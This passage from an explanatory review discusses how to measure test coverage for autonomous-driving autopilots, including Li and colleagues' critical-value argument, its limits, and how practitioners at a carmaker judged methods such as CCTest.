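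Another approach is to set minimum requirements and look for the smallest set of tests that meets them. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) requires a certain number of tests in each cell, tests at the edges of each parameter's intervals, and all combinations of two or three influential parameters. However, the tester chooses where those edges lie, and an autopilot may change its decision somewhere between them.

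All of these measures work best with a fixed list of parameters, but the number of vehicles in real traffic keeps changing. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026) therefore represents each scene as a network. Every road user is a point, and links show who is following whom, who is in a neighbouring lane and who is travelling the opposite way. A program searches the network for simple patterns, such as two vehicles in one lane with a third beside them, and calculates how much of the traffic they account for.

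This would show a tester which common traffic patterns a set of tests is missing. It is less suited to a yield-sign crossing because the network has no separate type of link for vehicles whose paths cross. By default, it also leaves out vehicles more than 100 metres apart, although Apollo's critical arriving distance from a standstill is 120 metres. A tester can change the distance limits.

### The argument that a few tests are enough

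Li and colleagues make the strongest case for a small number of tests. Their argument rests on four premises:

- **Few layouts:** for a driver, a road network consists of open road, merges and crossings, and each has its own rules.
- **Nearest vehicles:** only the next vehicle ahead and the first arriving vehicle on each joining road matter.
- **Hardest case:** an autopilot that passes at the critical values also passes every easier test.
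- **Later states:** a test that begins at the greatest distance also covers the positions and speeds the ego vehicle goes through on the way.

If all four hold, a tester needs only a few runs around the critical values for each starting speed, instead of 103,041.

The tester also has to choose which starting speeds to use. Li and colleagues show in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* how to estimate what the tests miss between the chosen speeds. Suppose Apollo starts 36 metres before the 24-metre zone of the yield-sign crossing. At 10 metres per second, its critical distances are about 98 metres for the arriving vehicle and 40 metres for the front vehicle. At 15 metres per second, they are about 76 and 52 metres.

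Taking the larger value of each distance gives 98 and 52 metres, which is enough room at any speed between 10 and 15. With distances of up to 320 metres, pairs with at least this much room make up about seven eighths of all pairs solvable at some speed in this range. Testing an intermediate speed would raise that share. Li and colleagues propose this ratio as a measure of coverage, but only for autopilots that are rational and determinate.

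### Where the argument breaks down

The premise about the hardest case holds only if the autopilot is rational, and the premise about later states holds only if it is determinate. None of the eight autopilots tested was both rational and determinate.

The premise that one layout can represent others like it can fail even at a single crossing. Li and colleagues report that autopilots can pass a test and then fail it when the tester rotates all the vehicles' positions on the map, keeping distances and speeds the same. If such an autopilot passes at a crossing that runs north to south, that doesn't show it would pass at an identical one that runs east to west.

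Roundabouts are harder to cover. Entering a small one is an ordinary merge, but in a two-lane roundabout the ego vehicle may have to merge, change lanes and leave within a few seconds. Testing the three manoeuvres separately does not show whether the autopilot can manage them in such quick succession. Random routes are unlikely to test this sequence, because Carla's ten built-in maps contain only two roundabouts.

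The calculation of the hardest case also allows for only one conflict at a time. On a main road with two-way traffic, the ego vehicle needs a gap in both directions at once, and an autopilot that judges each direction correctly on its own may still fail when it must judge both together. Adding a second arriving distance increases the grid from 81 runs to 729. LMDrive changed its decision when a second vehicle appeared behind the first, so vehicles behind the nearest ones can also affect what it does.

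Hidden vehicles are a problem for the same premise. Li and colleagues' model adds an imagined vehicle to a road only if no real one is in view there. If a lorry slowing to turn off the main road hides a car overtaking it, the nearest visible vehicle is the harmless one, and the model doesn't add another.

It is unclear what the hardest case is with pedestrians. An arriving vehicle is hardest to handle when it drives at the speed limit, but a pedestrian who hesitates halfway across can be harder to handle than one who walks quickly. Pedestrians can also step into the road anywhere, so the tester cannot work through a short list of joining lanes.

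Li and colleagues argue that developers should design autopilots to be testable, which above all means rational and determinate. This is reasonable to ask of modular autopilots, whose developers can rewrite the part that chooses the speed, but it is much harder to achieve with a neural network.

Better design would fix only the two premises that depend on the autopilot's consistency. Testers would still need separate tests for pedestrians, hidden vehicles and two-lane roundabouts.

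### What practitioners at a carmaker think

*From Research to Practice*, published in May 2026, examined how useful such methods are to a company that develops automated vehicles. The review does not name the company, but two of its four authors work at Volvo Cars. Four practitioners suggested 12 questions about testing. Five practitioners, only one of whom had helped write the questions, then rated each question from 1 to 5.

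Two questions about autopilots built as a single neural network tied for the highest average, 4.4: how this design changes the way a company should test, and how to argue that the tests are complete. General questions about coverage received 2.8 to 3.4.

The researchers then searched for studies on the two top questions and selected 17 from 1,389 papers. Sixteen generate critical scenarios, and only one deals with completeness. Its method finds real examples of manoeuvres such as lane changes, learns which parameter values occur together and produces plausible variations. The researchers summarised each study for 21 practitioners, including system architects, engineers and testers, and asked them whether it would be useful in their work.

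The practitioners rated CCTest highly and said it was in line with what they were already doing. As an example of a revealing test near the limit, they mentioned a situation in which only emergency braking might prevent a collision. However, they were judging a summary and had not tried CCTest on their own software.

The review lists obstacles for the methods as a group, but none specific to CCTest. Practitioners said that even simple scenarios have many parameters, and that it was often unclear how realistic the simulations were. Many methods also need several complicated tools that would be hard to add to the company's existing ones. Many of the company's scenarios are recordings that its testers cannot freely change.

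CCTest avoids some of these problems because it has simple formulas and only four main parameters. The recordings are probably the biggest obstacle, since interval refinement requires the tester to move the arriving vehicle by a few metres and rerun the scenario. Each autopilot also needs its own braking and acceleration figures.

After the one study on completeness, the practitioners still did not know what coverage to aim for, how much was achievable, how to measure it meaningfully or what they could conclude from it about safety. A company like this one will need answers before it applies for approval under Regulation No. 185.
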